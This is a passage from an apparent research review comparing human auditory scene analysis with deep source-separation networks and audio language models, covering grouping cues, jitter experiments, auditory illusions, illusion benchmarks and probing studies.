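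The first test combined two tones of three partials each. One had a fundamental of 110 Hz, and the other was up to an octave higher. Separation improved as the difference between the fundamentals grew to two semitones, and the benefit levels off at about the same point when people identify two simultaneous vowels. At seven semitones, the fundamentals were 110 and 165 Hz, so all the partials were multiples of 55 Hz. The network put nearly all the energy into one output, and the other contained weak partials at multiples of 55 Hz, some of which were not in the original sound. At 7.7 semitones, where the partials no longer fitted a single harmonic series, it separated the tones correctly. The Boston and Tsimane' listeners also tended to hear notes seven semitones apart as one sound.

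In one respect the network was less like a listener. It separated tones less well at every whole number of semitones between two and ten, including dissonant intervals. Li, Chen and Seeber attribute this to harmonicity, but that doesn't explain the dip at six semitones, where the ratio of the fundamentals is about 1.414, which isn't simple. The network may instead have learned from music that certain frequencies often occur together. 110 Hz is a standard note, an A, so tones a whole number of semitones above it are also notes on a normally tuned piano. If this explanation is right, the grouping came from a human tuning convention and not from how objects vibrate.

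Human-like frequency resolution also emerged without a simulated ear. *Auditory-like simultaneous separation mechanisms spontaneously learned by a deep source separation network* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022) reports that Conv-TasNet resembled people in how finely it resolved high and low frequencies and in which partials of a tone it could resolve. *Sound Source Separation Mechanisms of Different Deep Networks* (2022) extended the comparison to two networks with very different separators, DPRNN and DPT-Net. All three networks separated two pure tones more easily when the tones were further apart in frequency, and needed a smaller gap at low frequencies than at high ones. The human figures came from a standard model of how one tone masks another, not from new listeners. Human hearing shows this pattern because the cochlea's filters widen with frequency. The networks received raw waveforms,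 so their results are good evidence that natural sounds and the separation task can produce the same pattern, although people chose the sounds.

Harmonicity affected the three networks to different degrees. DPRNN and DPT-Net found two tones an octave apart noticeably harder to separate than tones at nearby intervals, but the effect was faint in Conv-TasNet. All three had trained on the same recordings for the same task, so how much a network relies on a cue can depend on its design, even when all the networks use that cue.

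### Tests of common onset and common fate

Li, Chen and Seeber tested common onset by delaying one of the two tones by up to 1.5 seconds. When the fundamentals were 1.6 semitones apart, harmonicity alone separated the tones only partly. At this spacing, delays of 10 to 20 milliseconds had little effect, but separation improved rapidly as the delay grew from 30 to 50 milliseconds, which is about the delay that affects grouping in people.

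When the fundamentals were seven semitones apart, the network put all the partials into one output whatever the delay, even when the first tone had played alone for 1.5 seconds. For Darwin and Sutherland's listeners, a perfectly tuned tone lost most of its influence on a vowel when it started just 32 milliseconds earlier. The comparison is not exact, because the network's tones faded in over 200 milliseconds, which makes their starting times less distinct. But that is unlikely to explain why a delay of 1.5 seconds did not separate the tones.

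Onset mattered more in a test where grouping over time competed with grouping of simultaneous sounds. Tone A alternated with a pair of lower tones, B and C. In one set of conditions, A and B were fairly close in frequency and followed each other quickly, so B could be grouped with either A or C. The network usually grouped B with C when they were an octave apart and started together, but it grouped B with A when C started slightly late or was out of tune. The network can therefore use a delay of 50 milliseconds or less as a cue, at least when the other cues are evenly balanced.

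The tests of common fate used two tones with fundamentals 1.5 semitones apart. Separation improved when one tone rose and fell in loudness, especially at three or four times a second, which is about the rate of syllables in speech. It also improved when all the partials of one tone wavered in frequency together, most at a depth of 3% to 5%. People seem to gain less from such changes. Brandewie and Oxenham (2015), in *Retroactive Streaming Fails to Improve Concurrent Vowel Identification*, cite earlier work in which differences in how two vowels changed in loudness or frequency did little to help listeners separate them.

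The result for frequency also has the problem that Carlyon found in experiments on people. The partials of the wavering tone stayed in tune with one another, but its fundamental moved relative to the other tone's. With a 4% swing in each direction, the difference between the fundamentals varied from about 0.8 to 2.2 semitones. Separation by harmonicity improves over this range, so the network could have benefited from the wider gaps without comparing how the partials moved. A test with inharmonic tones, like Carlyon's, would show whether the network uses shared movement as a separate cue.

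### A small shift that breaks separation

Parikh, Kavalerov and colleagues (2022), in *Harmonicity Plays a Critical Role*, tested Conv-TasNet and DPT-Net after training on mixtures of two people reading sentences from the Wall Street Journal. They made the speech inharmonic by almost the same method that Popham and colleagues had used with listeners, moving each partial by a random fraction of the fundamental frequency:

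fₙ = n × F0 + Jₙ × F0, where Jₙ lies between −J and J

Here n is the number of the partial and J is the maximum jitter. For a voice with a fundamental of 100 Hz and a jitter of 3%, no partial moves by more than 3 Hz:

| Partial | Normal frequency | Range after jitter | Largest shift relative to the partial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 Hz | 97–103 Hz | 3% |
| 2 | 200 Hz | 197–203 Hz | 1.5% |
| 3 | 300 Hz | 297–303 Hz | 1% |
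| 6 | 600 Hz | 597–603 Hz | 0.5% |
| 10 | 1,000 Hz | 997–1,003 Hz | 0.3% |

This small change almost stopped the networks from separating the voices. When both voices had a jitter of 3%, Conv-TasNet's improvement fell from 15.4 to 0.7 dB and DPT-Net's from 20.2 to 0.7 dB. At 0.7 dB, the voice has only about 1.2 times the energy of the error, so each output is little better than the original mixture. Popham and colleagues' listeners lost only about a fifth of the words, even with much larger shifts.

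Parikh and colleagues call a jitter of 3% imperceptible, but they report no listening test. This jitter shifts most partials by less than the 1% to 3% at which people hear one mistuned partial as a separate sound, but trained listeners can detect smaller shifts in steady tones by other means, such as roughness. Popham and colleagues found that speech sounded less natural as jitter increased, but the smallest jitter they tested was 10%. Listeners might therefore notice a jitter of 3%, although it would probably do little to stop them from following the words.

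The networks also did much worse when only one voice was inharmonic, although not as badly as when both were. A network that used harmonic cancellation could have removed the normal voice and recovered the inharmonic one. In a similar test, Conv-TasNet could separate normal speech from harmonic tones but not from inharmonic ones, even though it could in principle have cancelled the harmonic parts of the speech. These failures suggest that Conv-TasNet needs each source to have a harmonic pattern.

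Li, Chen and Seeber also tested inharmonic speech, and their network's performance fell less. With both voices at 10% jitter, its improvement fell from 12.5 to 4.1 dB. As a control, they resynthesised the speech without jitter. This alone reduced the improvement by about 2 dB, so inharmonicity caused only the rest of the loss. A similar effect of resynthesis could explain only a small part of the collapse in the other study. The results may instead differ because one network was trained on many kinds of sound and the other only on speech, but nobody has compared the two kinds of training under the same conditions.

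### Training on inharmonic speech

If networks depend on harmonicity only because normal speech is always harmonic, training on inharmonic speech should help them separate it. Parikh and colleagues trained Conv-TasNet only on voices with 30% jitter. It then improved mixtures of such voices by 10.6 dB, compared with 15.3 dB for a normally trained network on normal speech. But it separated normal or slightly jittered speech poorly. Training on both normal and inharmonic speech restored its performance only on normal speech.

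Their conclusion that these networks cannot learn to separate inharmonic mixtures is too strong, because an improvement of 10.6 dB leaves each voice with around 11 times the energy of the error. The network must have used other information, such as the way a voice's partials rise and fall together. Their explanation for the remaining difficulty is more convincing. The fundamental frequency alone determines where all the partials of a normal voice should be, but the partials of an inharmonic voice can be arranged in countless ways, and training can cover only a few of them.

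### Missing partials

People still hear a tone's pitch when its lowest partials are missing, but Conv-TasNet failed to separate alternating tones that lacked the fundamental and some other low partials. *An Empirical Analysis on the Vulnerabilities of End-to-End Speech Segregation Models* (Parikh, Rochette and colleagues, 2022) examined this more closely with tones at 117 and 201 Hz. The network separated them when they consisted of partials 1 to 3, but not partials 4 to 8. Adding the fifth partial to the first three gave the network more information but also made it fail, apparently because of the gap left by the missing fourth partial.

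The same weakness appeared with speech. Removing the band from 350 to 400 Hz reduced Conv-TasNet's score from over 15 dB to 6.8 dB. *No interaction between fundamental-frequency differences and spectral region* found that the benefit listeners got from a pitch difference between competing voices did not depend on which part of the spectrum carried it.

Much of this fragility comes from the encoder. When Parikh and colleagues replaced the learned encoder with a fixed spectrogram and trained the network on the same speech, it separated all three sets of tones but did worse overall on normal speech. They had stated in an earlier paper, without giving figures, that networks with spectrograms shared the weaknesses described there, so a fixed spectrogram may help with missing partials but not with shifted ones.

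The follow-up study also found that Conv-TasNet put the lower voice in the first output in 86% of mixtures, although nobody had trained it to sort voices by pitch. Permutation invariant training accepts either order of outputs, but a network still has to keep each voice in the same output from one moment to the next. When Parikh and colleagues briefly silenced the lower of two alternating tones, a version of the network that could not use later sound made errors for a short time, but silencing the higher tone caused none.

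### Do people fuse sounds that start and stop together?

Conv-TasNet can separate two harmonic tones that start and stop at exactly the same time. Parikh and colleagues argue that this is another difference from people, who would group everything into one sound, as temporal coherence predicts. The theory does predict this, even for the model in *Segregating Complex Sound Sources through Temporal Coherence*, which has additional channels for pitch, because two simultaneous tones would activate their pitch channels at the same times.

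This claim, if applied to people, conflicts with experiments in which a difference in fundamental frequency helped listeners identify two simultaneous vowels. According to *Neural Representation of Concurrent Vowels in Macaque Primary Auditory Cortex*, a difference of four semitones is enough for people to hear two separate sounds, each with its own pitch.

People can sometimes recognise two familiar vowels played together from the overall shape of the spectrum, so identifying both doesn't prove that they heard two sounds. In Brandewie and Oxenham's experiment, listeners identified a given vowel about three-quarters of the time even though both vowels had the same fundamental. They did no worse when every partial had a jitter of 30%. This doesn't contradict the results for inharmonic speech, because these vowels had no pitch difference for the jitter to remove.

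*Binaural fusion and mis-identification of spatially separated concurrent vowels* (Pierre, Dean and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence because its listeners could report either one vowel or two. Ten people with normal hearing reported a single vowel on about 75% of trials when the two vowels had the same fundamental frequency, but on fewer than 30% when the fundamentals were far apart. The vowels came from loudspeakers on opposite sides of the listener, which may have made them easier to separate. But the loudspeakers stayed in place, so location alone cannot explain why listeners fused the vowels less often as the pitch difference grew.

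People can therefore separate some synchronous sounds by their fundamental frequencies, as Conv-TasNet can. Sounds in which harmonicity is absent or conflicts with timing provide better evidence of a difference between the network and listeners.

### Having a cue and weighting it

Both groups can be right about their own results, because a network can use a human grouping cue but weight it very differently than listeners do. As an invented example, suppose that a listener and a network each add up the evidence that two components belong together. Each cue adds its weight if it favours grouping and subtracts it if it favours separation, and a positive total means one sound. The listener gives harmonicity a weight of 1 and timing a weight of 2, while the network gives harmonicity 3 and timing 1.

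| Sound | Listener | Network |
|---|---|---|
| In tune, starting together | 1 + 2 = 3, one sound | 3 + 1 = 4, one sound |
| In tune, starting apart | 1 − 2 = −1, two sounds | 3 − 1 = 2, one sound |
| Out of tune, starting together | −1 + 2 = 1, one sound | −3 + 1 = −2, two sounds |

The two learners agree about ordinary voices, in which the cues agree. Changing either cue shifts both learners' totals in the same direction, so a test of only whether a cue has an effect would find that both cues affect both learners. The learners disagree whenever the cues conflict. The second row resembles the delayed tones at seven semitones, which Conv-TasNet failed to separate, and the third resembles inharmonic speech.

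A network might instead give harmonicity no more weight than people do but tolerate less mistuning. It would then treat partials jittered by 3% as completely inharmonic, while a listener would find them only slightly off. Comparing networks and people at many combinations of mistuning and onset delay would show whether they differ in weighting or in tolerance.

Differences in task also exaggerate the contrast. A separation network has to return an accurate waveform, while listeners in these experiments only had to name words or vowels. An output that scores 0.7 dB is a serious failure for the network, but a listener might still understand one of the voices in it, as people often do with an unprocessed mixture.

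This partly supports the natural abstraction hypothesis. As the hypothesis predicts, networks without a simulated cochlea learned to use harmonicity when harmonic sources were common in their training data. But the theory of natural latents concerns which quantities a learner tracks, not how it combines them when they imply different groupings. Two learners could both track fundamental frequency and onset time, as the theory predicts, and still divide the same mixture differently.

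### Newer separation networks

No published study appears to have repeated the jitter tests on separation networks from 2025 or 2026. The closest evidence is from *Robustness of Speech Separation Models for Similar-pitch Speakers* (Lay, Zaczek and colleagues, 2024), which compared four networks on voices with similar and different pitches. All four were trained on the Wall Street Journal mixtures. The table shows how many decibels better each network did when the voices differed in pitch by at least 60 Hz than when they were closer.

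| Network | Year | Advantage on the Wall Street Journal test set | Advantage on a different set of recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chimera++ | 2018 | 2.1 dB | 3.7 dB |
| Conv-TasNet | 2018 | 2.8 dB | 4.3 dB |
| SepFormer | 2021 | 0.9 dB | 4.8 dB |
| MossFormer | 2023 | 0.7 dB | 2.5 dB |

A pitch difference hardly helped the newer networks on familiar kinds of recording, but it still helped on new recordings. The networks may therefore have learned details of the training set that compensate for similar pitch there but not elsewhere. The new recordings came from only two men and two women, so voices with similar pitch would mostly have belonged to people of the same sex and may have been alike in other ways. The 60 Hz limit is also broad, since it counts voices at 100 and 150 Hz as similar although they are seven semitones apart.

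Pitch still matters in some networks. The network in *Don't Listen to Me* (2026), which removes the user's own voice from a recording, did worse when the other speaker's voice was in the same pitch range. Networks can also use other cues, such as direction. In *Leveraging Spatial Cues from Cochlear Implant Microphones to Efficiently Enhance Speech Separation* (2025), separation improved as talkers moved further apart, but only if the input carried enough information about direction. Neither study changed harmonicity while keeping the rest of the voice the same. *Optimized feature gains explain and predict successes and failures* (2026) did so with a model of attention. The model qualitatively matched the modest drop in performance that people show with inharmonic speech, but its task was to recognise words from one talker, not to reconstruct every voice.

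It is also unclear whether separation networks represent individual sounds internally, as listeners do. *Hear Every Sound Object* (2026) points out that many current networks build one shared representation of the whole mixture and read each output from it, without representing each source separately. Some newer designs split the shared representation into one part per source. Testing them with delayed and mistuned partials would show which part each partial joins, and therefore whether the network groups sounds internally as people do.

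## Do networks hear the illusions that people hear?

A separation network can score well without hearing as people do. Illusions are a stricter test because what people hear differs from what is in the signal. If a steady tone stops, loud noise fills the gap, and the tone starts again as the noise ends, people hear one tone that continues behind the noise. A network that detects two short tones describes the signal correctly but doesn't hear it as people do.

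The human mistake is sensible because noise that loud would hide a tone, so the signal would be almost the same if the tone had continued. Tones also rarely stop and restart exactly at the edges of an unrelated noise. The natural abstraction hypothesis predicts that capable networks will share illusions like this, which come from regularities in the world, but not illusions that begin in the human ear.

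### Working backwards from a sound to its sources

Cusimano and colleagues wrote a program that generates sounds from descriptions of their sources, then used it to work out which sources probably produced a given sound. A scene can contain any number of sources, and each source produces noise, harmonic sounds or whistles (which have a single partial). Each source emits a series of events, which have a start, an end and a loudness that can vary over time. Events from harmonic sources and whistles also have a fundamental frequency that can change. Events from the same source tend to be alike, though some sources vary more than others. For example, a hammer makes short, even sounds, while a sparrow's notes are longer and more varied.

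The program rates each possible scene by Bayes' rule:

P(scene | sound) ∝ P(scene) × P(sound | scene)

The first factor on the right is the prior, the probability of the scene before the sound is heard. Cusimano and colleagues fitted the priors to recordings of speech, musical instruments, birdsong and noisy sounds. The second factor measures how well the scene explains the sound. The program synthesises the scene and compares the cochleagram of the result with that of the real sound.

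An example with invented numbers shows how this produces the illusion of a continuous tone. Suppose that, before the sound is heard, one long tone is ten times as probable as two short tones that happen to fit around the noise.

| Explanation | Prior | Fit, loud noise | Prior × fit | Fit, quiet noise | Prior × fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One long tone | 10 | 1 | 10 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| Two short tones | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

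When the noise is loud, both explanations fit equally well, so the probability of the long tone equals its prior, 10/11 or 91%. When the noise is quiet, a continuing tone would show up in the cochleagram. None does, so the probability of the long tone falls to about 1%.

There are too many possible scenes for the program to rate them all, so a neural network trained on sounds the program generated proposes likely events. The program works forward through the sound and tries adding each proposed event to an existing source, giving it a new source, or leaving it out. It adjusts the details of each candidate scene by gradient descent and keeps the most probable scenes for the next step. In experiments where the original listeners chose between given answers, Cusimano and colleagues usually supplied the matching scenes, and the program only had to compare them.

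The program contains no rule for grouping partials that are in tune or start together. It groups them because it assumes that all the partials of a harmonic event are multiples of one fundamental and start at the same moment, so a mistuned or early partial requires a second source. In the worked example of a five-partial note, the complete latent consisted of a fundamental, an onset time and an envelope, and the program describes an event in nearly the same way.

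### Human illusions that the model reproduces

Some of the illusions involve filling in hidden sound. In the classic experiment, tones were interrupted by noise that had little energy around 1,000 Hz. Tones at that frequency had to be much quieter than others before listeners heard them as continuous, and they were much easier to detect in the noise. The model showed both effects. It also matched human perception of a soft noise that becomes louder and then soft again. People hear a burst of loud noise on top of a continuing soft one if the change is abrupt, but a single noise that swells if it is gradual. The model inferred two sources when the change took 1 millisecond and one when it took 252 milliseconds.

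The model also reproduced human grouping of simultaneous partials. It assigned a mistuned partial to a separate whistle, although this took more mistuning than it does for trained listeners. A tone that started 32 or 240 milliseconds before a vowel lost its influence on the vowel, as it did for Darwin and Sutherland's listeners. When one partial of a tone switched on and off, the model assigned it to a separate whistle only if it was low in the series, whereas people can hear partials separately up to about the tenth. Cusimano and colleagues attribute the differences to their cochleagram, which represented frequency imprecisely because it had only 64 filters.

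In another test, the even-numbered partials of a tone wavered together while the odd-numbered ones stayed steady. People heard two sources, and the model also detected two. As in other experiments on common fate, mistuning alone could explain this result.

The model matched people on van Noorden's alternating tones. It gave two streams a higher probability than one when the tones were far apart in frequency and followed each other quickly, and the probability of two streams rose as the pattern repeated. One stream and two streams had about equal probability in much of the range where people sometimes hear one and sometimes two. In a different test, a rising series of tones alternated with a falling one, so that their paths crossed. People hear the high tones and the low tones as two melodies that approach each other and turn back. But if the rising tones are harmonic and the falling ones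 are pure tones, people hear the paths cross. The model's results matched people's in both cases.

Cusimano and colleagues also tested the model on 50 two-second mixtures of everyday sounds. In one experiment, 64 people heard each mixture and then chose which of two sounds it had contained. They chose correctly about 80% of the time when the sounds were the model's reconstructions and about 85% of the time when they were the original recordings. The model split the sound of an impact into several sources when its partials died away at different rates, because in the model a source's spectrum keeps the same shape. People hear such a sound as one thing, so they evidently use a richer description of sources than the model does. The plucked string raised the same problem for the theory of natural latents.

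### Removing one assumption at a time

To find out which assumptions mattered, Cusimano and colleagues changed them one at a time and tested the model on the illusions again. In one version, all sources shared the same typical settings, so their events were about the same length and their pitch and loudness varied to the same degree. This made the model's results significantly less like people's.

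Another version of the model replaced the fitted priors for how much and how quickly pitch, loudness and spectrum vary with uniform ones, which made a wide range of settings equally probable. This did no detectable harm overall (p = 0.30). The model therefore needs to allow for many kinds of source, but its priors do not need to reflect exactly how common each kind is. The basic assumption that sources emit events with distinct beginnings and ends, and smooth changes in between, matters more.

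If human grouping depended on exact statistics, learners trained on different recordings would probably group sounds differently. Learners that rely on broad structure are more likely to agree, as the natural abstraction hypothesis predicts. But the researchers wrote that structure into the program after studying everyday sounds, so the result doesn't show that a network would discover it.

Some finer assumptions did matter. In the original model, harmonic sources tend to have smoother spectra than noises. When the assumptions for the two kinds of source were swapped, the model no longer matched people on two illusions in which one sound hides part of another's spectrum. The original model also allows a source to change its sound between events, as a panting dog does when it breathes in and out. Without this allowance, the model favoured two streams even where people hear one.

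### Separation networks on the same illusions

Cusimano and colleagues gave the illusions to six published separation networks. Two were versions of Conv-TasNet trained on pairs of voices, one with background noise and one without. SepFormer also separated pairs of voices, Hybrid Transformer Demucs separated music into drums, bass, vocals and the rest, and two related networks separated sounds of any kind. For each experiment, the researchers calculated:

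dissimilarity = (1 − r) / (1 − r₀)

Here r is the correlation between the network's results and the human results, and r₀ is the correlation when the unprocessed sound is treated as the output. If r₀ is 0.6 and r is 0.9, the dissimilarity is 0.1/0.4, or 0.25. A score of 0 is a perfect match, and a score of 1 means the network does no better than the unprocessed sound. Averaged over all the illusions, the generative model matched people significantly better than any of the networks did. It also matched them better in each category of illusion, which were filling in, simultaneous grouping and sequential grouping.

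The networks might have failed because their training recordings contained nothing like the tones and noises in the illusions. To test this, the researchers trained a separation network on about 420 hours of mixtures from the generative model. They trained 16 versions with different settings and kept the one that matched people best, but it still did significantly worse than the generative model.

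This is some evidence against convergence, because the network learned from sounds that followed the generative model's assumptions exactly, yet it did not group sounds in the same way. A defender of the natural abstraction hypothesis could answer that the network had a narrow task, since it only had to return waveforms, not describe sources or events. The network may also have been too weak to learn the structure of its training sounds. Cusimano and colleagues likewise suggest that separation may be the wrong task, or that current networks may not be good enough at it.

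### Was the comparison fair to the networks?

A separation network outputs waveforms, whereas listeners gave judgements such as "one stream" or "two". The researchers therefore prepared a set of sounds for each possible judgement and took the network's answer to be the judgement whose sounds were closest to its outputs. The generative model had an advantage because in most experiments it could compare the listener's options directly. In a fairer version, Cusimano and colleagues made the model find its own explanation of each sound. They then turned that explanation into waveforms and scored them exactly as they scored the networks' outputs. Overall, the model matched people about as well as before, and still better than every network did.

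For van Noorden's tones, "one stream" was represented by the whole mixture in one output and silence in another, but a network trained only to separate two voices has never been trained to leave an output silent. There is also no obvious reason to expect Demucs to put high and low pure tones into different outputs, because neither is a drum, a bass or a voice. Training on the model's own sounds answers the objection about unfamiliar material, but not the objection that waveforms are an awkward way to express a judgement.

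The choice of illusions may also have helped the generative model. Cusimano and colleagues started with a list of well-known illusions but dropped one that involves repeated sounds because the model would have needed a new component to handle it. They acknowledge that they knew what kinds of sound the illusions contained when they designed the model. The scoring method also allows a model that needs several times more mistuning than people do to score well, if its thresholds rise and fall across conditions as people's do.

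These reservations weaken the comparison but do not reverse its result. The result is also compatible with Li, Chen and Seeber's finding that Conv-TasNet learned several human grouping cues. They mainly tested whether each cue affected separation, whereas Cusimano and colleagues tested whether the whole pattern of results matched people's. A network that relies too heavily on harmonicity could pass the first test and fail the second. Cusimano and colleagues cite the earlier study as a reason to think a different network might do better.

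### Asking audio language models what they hear

An audio language model answers questions about a recording in words, so researchers can question it much as they would a human listener. The *Auditory Illusion Benchmark for Large Audio Language Models*, from September 2026, tested models this way on ten illusions. It classes three as mainly acoustic: the missing fundamental, where people hear the pitch of a partial that is absent; the Tartini tone, an additional low tone that people hear when two other tones sound together; and the Zwicker tone, a faint tone that people hear after certain noises stop.

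The other seven illusions are also supposed to depend on knowledge or expectation. They include speech that begins to sound like singing when it repeats, a speech sound that people hear even though noise has replaced it, and Shepard tones, which seem to rise or fall endlessly. The group also includes the tone that seems to continue through noise, but the generative model reproduces that illusion without any knowledge of language or music, so human-like answers in this group don't have to come from language.

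The human answers came from 20 people with absolute pitch, meaning that they can name a note without hearing a reference note. The researchers chose them because some of the illusions require judgements about individual notes, but such people are rare and may not represent listeners in general. The benchmark kept only sounds that produced the intended illusion in this group and took the majority's answer as the human one. It also included control sounds without the illusion. It has three scores for the illusory sounds:

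- Human-likeness accuracy is the share of answers that match the usual human answer.
- Reality alignment is the share of answers that correctly describe the signal.
- The illusion susceptibility index is the first score minus the second, so it runs from −1 (always literal) to 1 (always human-like).

Audio Flamingo 3 had the highest average susceptibility among the ten models at 0.455, the difference between its rates of human answers (59.5%) and literal answers (14%). Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 0.200, with mostly literal answers for the acoustic illusions and mostly human-like answers for the others. The researchers suggest that these human-like answers come from knowledge of language and music rather than from similar low-level hearing. Results from *RAIL* (2026), another benchmark of audio language models, fit this explanation. Models typically scored 0.56 to 0.74 on listening tasks where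 knowledge of language helps, but only 0.31 to 0.42 on purely perceptual ones.

### Fixed answers and reworded questions

A model that did not use the audio could still appear susceptible if it happened to favour the illusory answers. The *Auditory Illusion Benchmark for Large Audio Language Models* reports an average susceptibility of 0.799 for a strategy of always choosing those answers. Its control sounds are meant to detect such strategies.

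| Model or strategy | Susceptibility, acoustic | Controls correct, acoustic | Susceptibility, knowledge | Controls correct, knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.000 | 100% | 1.000 | 100% |
| Always the illusory answer | 1.000 | 11% | 0.744 | 61% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 0.271 | 40% | 0.505 | 59% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.478 | 74% | 0.385 | 54% |
| Qwen2-Audio-Instruct | −0.541 | 73% | −0.230 | 64% |
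| Qwen2-Audio-Instruct, reworded questions | −1.000 | 100% | −0.876 | 38% |

The controls work poorly for the illusions that involve knowledge. For these illusions, the fixed strategy beats both Audio Flamingo 3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on susceptibility and on the controls, so neither model's scores are good evidence that it hears them.

Literal answers to the acoustic illusions could similarly reflect a preference for one answer. Each question has two options, and the illusory answer is right for only 11% of the acoustic controls, so a model that always gave the other answer would get 89% of the controls right and appear completely literal. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 74% of them right. *Hearing Like Humans?* (2026) found a similar problem when it asked models whether invented words sounded rounded or pointed. A preference for one answer, or for an option's position in the question, could produce a pattern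 that looked human.

Rewording the questions changed the scores by up to about 0.6, more than most of the differences between models. With the new wording, Qwen2-Audio-Instruct's answers to the acoustic illusions became entirely literal, and its score on the acoustic controls rose from 73% to 100%, which it could not have achieved by always giving the same answer. The model could apparently already tell these sounds apart, but its answers to the original questions did not show it.

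Even if models reliably described only the frequencies present in the audio, the strength of this evidence against the natural abstraction hypothesis would depend on the illusion. The Tartini tone is usually explained as a distortion that arises in the human hearing system, so there is no reason to expect a network without a simulated ear to hear it. With the missing fundamental, the waveform does repeat at the absent frequency, and a model could represent that repetition while correctly reporting that the partial is missing. The benchmark combines the scores for the three acoustic illusions, so it can't show whether models treat these cases differently.

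The benchmark also included only one Google model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Live* (McNeal, 2026) describes two later voice models, Gemini 3.8 Live from September and Gemini 4 Live from December. *Google introduces three Gemini 4 models in November AI update* (EconoTimes, 2026) names three more newer models, Gemini 4 Neon, Carbon and Hydrogen. The benchmark did not test any of these five, Alibaba's Qwen3-Omni, or any OpenAI model.

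### Does an answer reveal what the model represents?

Most audio language models have three parts. An encoder turns sound into lists of numbers, a projector converts these into a form the language model can accept, and the language model writes the answer. A wrong answer might mean the encoder lost the relevant information or the later parts did not use it.

In *SonicBench*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these possibilities with 2,400 questions about 12 basic properties of sound, such as pitch, loudness, duration and direction. They made the differences large enough to be obvious to people. Three listeners who answered a sample of 240 questions got 91% right. The best of 36 systems, Qwen3-Omni, got 72%, and about half were close to the 50% expected from guessing. Audio Flamingo 3, which was the most susceptible to illusions, got 49% overall and between 46% and 51% on every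 property. This is another reason to doubt that its answers about illusions are based on the audio.

The pattern of errors also differed from people's. People usually found it easier to compare two sounds than to judge one alone. For pitch, they got 100% of comparisons and 87% of single judgements right, whereas Qwen3-Omni got 83% of comparisons and 90% of single judgements right.

Sun and colleagues then trained probes on the encoders of eight systems. Averaged over all the properties, each probe was right at least 60% of the time, while most of the complete models scored about 50%. For some properties, including pitch and loudness, the probes were right up to about 90% of the time. The researchers conclude that the main bottleneck comes after the encoder. For Qwen2.5-Omni and Qwen3-Omni, however, the complete models did at least as well as the probes.

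The probes had an advantage, since they were trained on half of the questions for each task, while the models were given no training questions. Probes can also underestimate an encoder. They often did badly at recognising texture, but several complete models recognised it correctly more than 90% of the time, so the information must have been in their encoders. The method also requires a separate encoder, which the version of Gemma that Rahul and colleagues examined doesn't have.

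*Where Does the Sound Go?* (Jo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) followed the information through the language model as well. Jo and colleagues attached each of five encoders to the same small language model. With one encoder, a probe was right 90% of the time on a dataset of musical notes, but the model's multiple-choice answers were right only 8% of the time. Probes on the language model's last layer also did much better than its answers. Jo and colleagues then retrained only the weights that produce the answer letters, which raised accuracy by 30 to 42 percentage points on average, depending on the encoder.

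That experiment shows that a very small change is enough for the model to turn the information into correct answers. But training those weights is much like training a probe on the last layer, so it doesn't show that the original model used the information for anything. Models also fail at different points. *Heard but Not Heeded* (2026) found that probes on the encoders could identify tone of voice about 82% to 85% of the time, while the models' answers were right only 20% to 54% of the time. One model lost the information before it reached the language model. Another did use the information, but described tones of voice in different terms than the test did.

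A model's written explanations are no safer as evidence. In one of Sun and colleagues' examples, MiMo-Audio had to decide whether a clip was longer than 2.4 seconds. It wrote a coherent chain of reasoning that gave the length as about 2.5 seconds, but its answer was wrong.

None of these studies used probes to test for illusions, but a tone interrupted by noise would be a good candidate. A researcher could train a probe to distinguish continuous tones from interrupted ones when the noise is too quiet to hide the gap, then apply it to interrupted tones with loud noise in the gap. If the probe classified these as continuous, but only when the noise was loud enough to hide a tone, the network's representation would match the human illusion, regardless of the model's verbal answers.

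## When does a network come to hear as people do?

When a network and a listener disagree about a sound, they usually differ in their ears, in the sounds they have heard and in what they had to do with those sounds, so the disagreement alone doesn't show which difference caused it. Researchers can separate these causes by training the same network several times and changing one condition each time. They can't do this with people, who can't grow up with a different cochlea or in a world without echoes. Changing the training sounds should matter most if human hearing mainly reflects the structure of sound, and changing the simulated ear should matter most if it mainly reflects the observer.

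### Pitch with an altered ear

Saddler, Gonzalez and McDermott (2021), in *Deep neural network models reveal interplay of peripheral coding and stimulus statistics*, trained networks to identify the fundamental frequency of 50-millisecond clips of speech and musical instruments, mixed with background noise. Each network chose among 700 values between 80 and 1,000 Hz. Its input was simulated activity in the auditory nerve, which carries signals from the cochlea to the brain. They trained 400 network designs, then ran five classic listening experiments on the ten most accurate, using artificial tones that had not appeared in training.

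The ten networks mostly behaved like human listeners. People judge pitch more precisely when a tone contains low-numbered partials, and so did the networks, although their precision dropped at a slightly lower partial number. Mistuning one low partial by 3% or 4% shifted the pitch of the whole tone for both people and networks, but by less for the networks. Of all 400 designs, those that did better on the training task also matched people better in four of the five experiments.

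The training labels were fundamental frequencies, so these results don't show that a network would discover pitch without such labels. But nobody specified which partials the networks should rely on, or how they should respond to strange tones. The experiments with altered ears and sounds test where those traits come from.

Each auditory nerve fibre tends to fire at the same point in each cycle of a sound, which is called phase locking. In the standard simulation of these fibres, phase locking weakens above about 3,000 Hz. When Saddler and colleagues lowered this limit to 1,000, 320 or 50 Hz and retrained the networks, their pitch judgements became less precise and less like people's. Raising the limit to 6,000 or 9,000 Hz made little difference.

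The width of the cochlea's filters mattered much less. Networks with filters twice as wide, half as wide or evenly spaced still lost precision at around the sixth partial, although many researchers had thought that people rely on low partials because the cochlea separates only those. Halving the width improved the smallest detectable change in fundamental frequency only from 0.32% to 0.27%.

Oxenham (2023), in *Questions and controversies surrounding the perception and neural coding of pitch*, doubts that this result applies to people. Wider filters are associated with poorer pitch perception in people with hearing loss, and filter width also affects pitch perception in other species. Oxenham suggests that the networks did not need narrow filters because they had complete access to the timing information in the simulated nerve, which a brain may not have. Saddler and colleagues also did not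 test tones whose partials all lie above 8,000 Hz. People can hear the pitch of these tones, even though phase locking is probably too weak to use at such high frequencies. The experiment therefore shows that a network can learn human-like pitch perception from precise timing, but it does not show that people perceive pitch this way.

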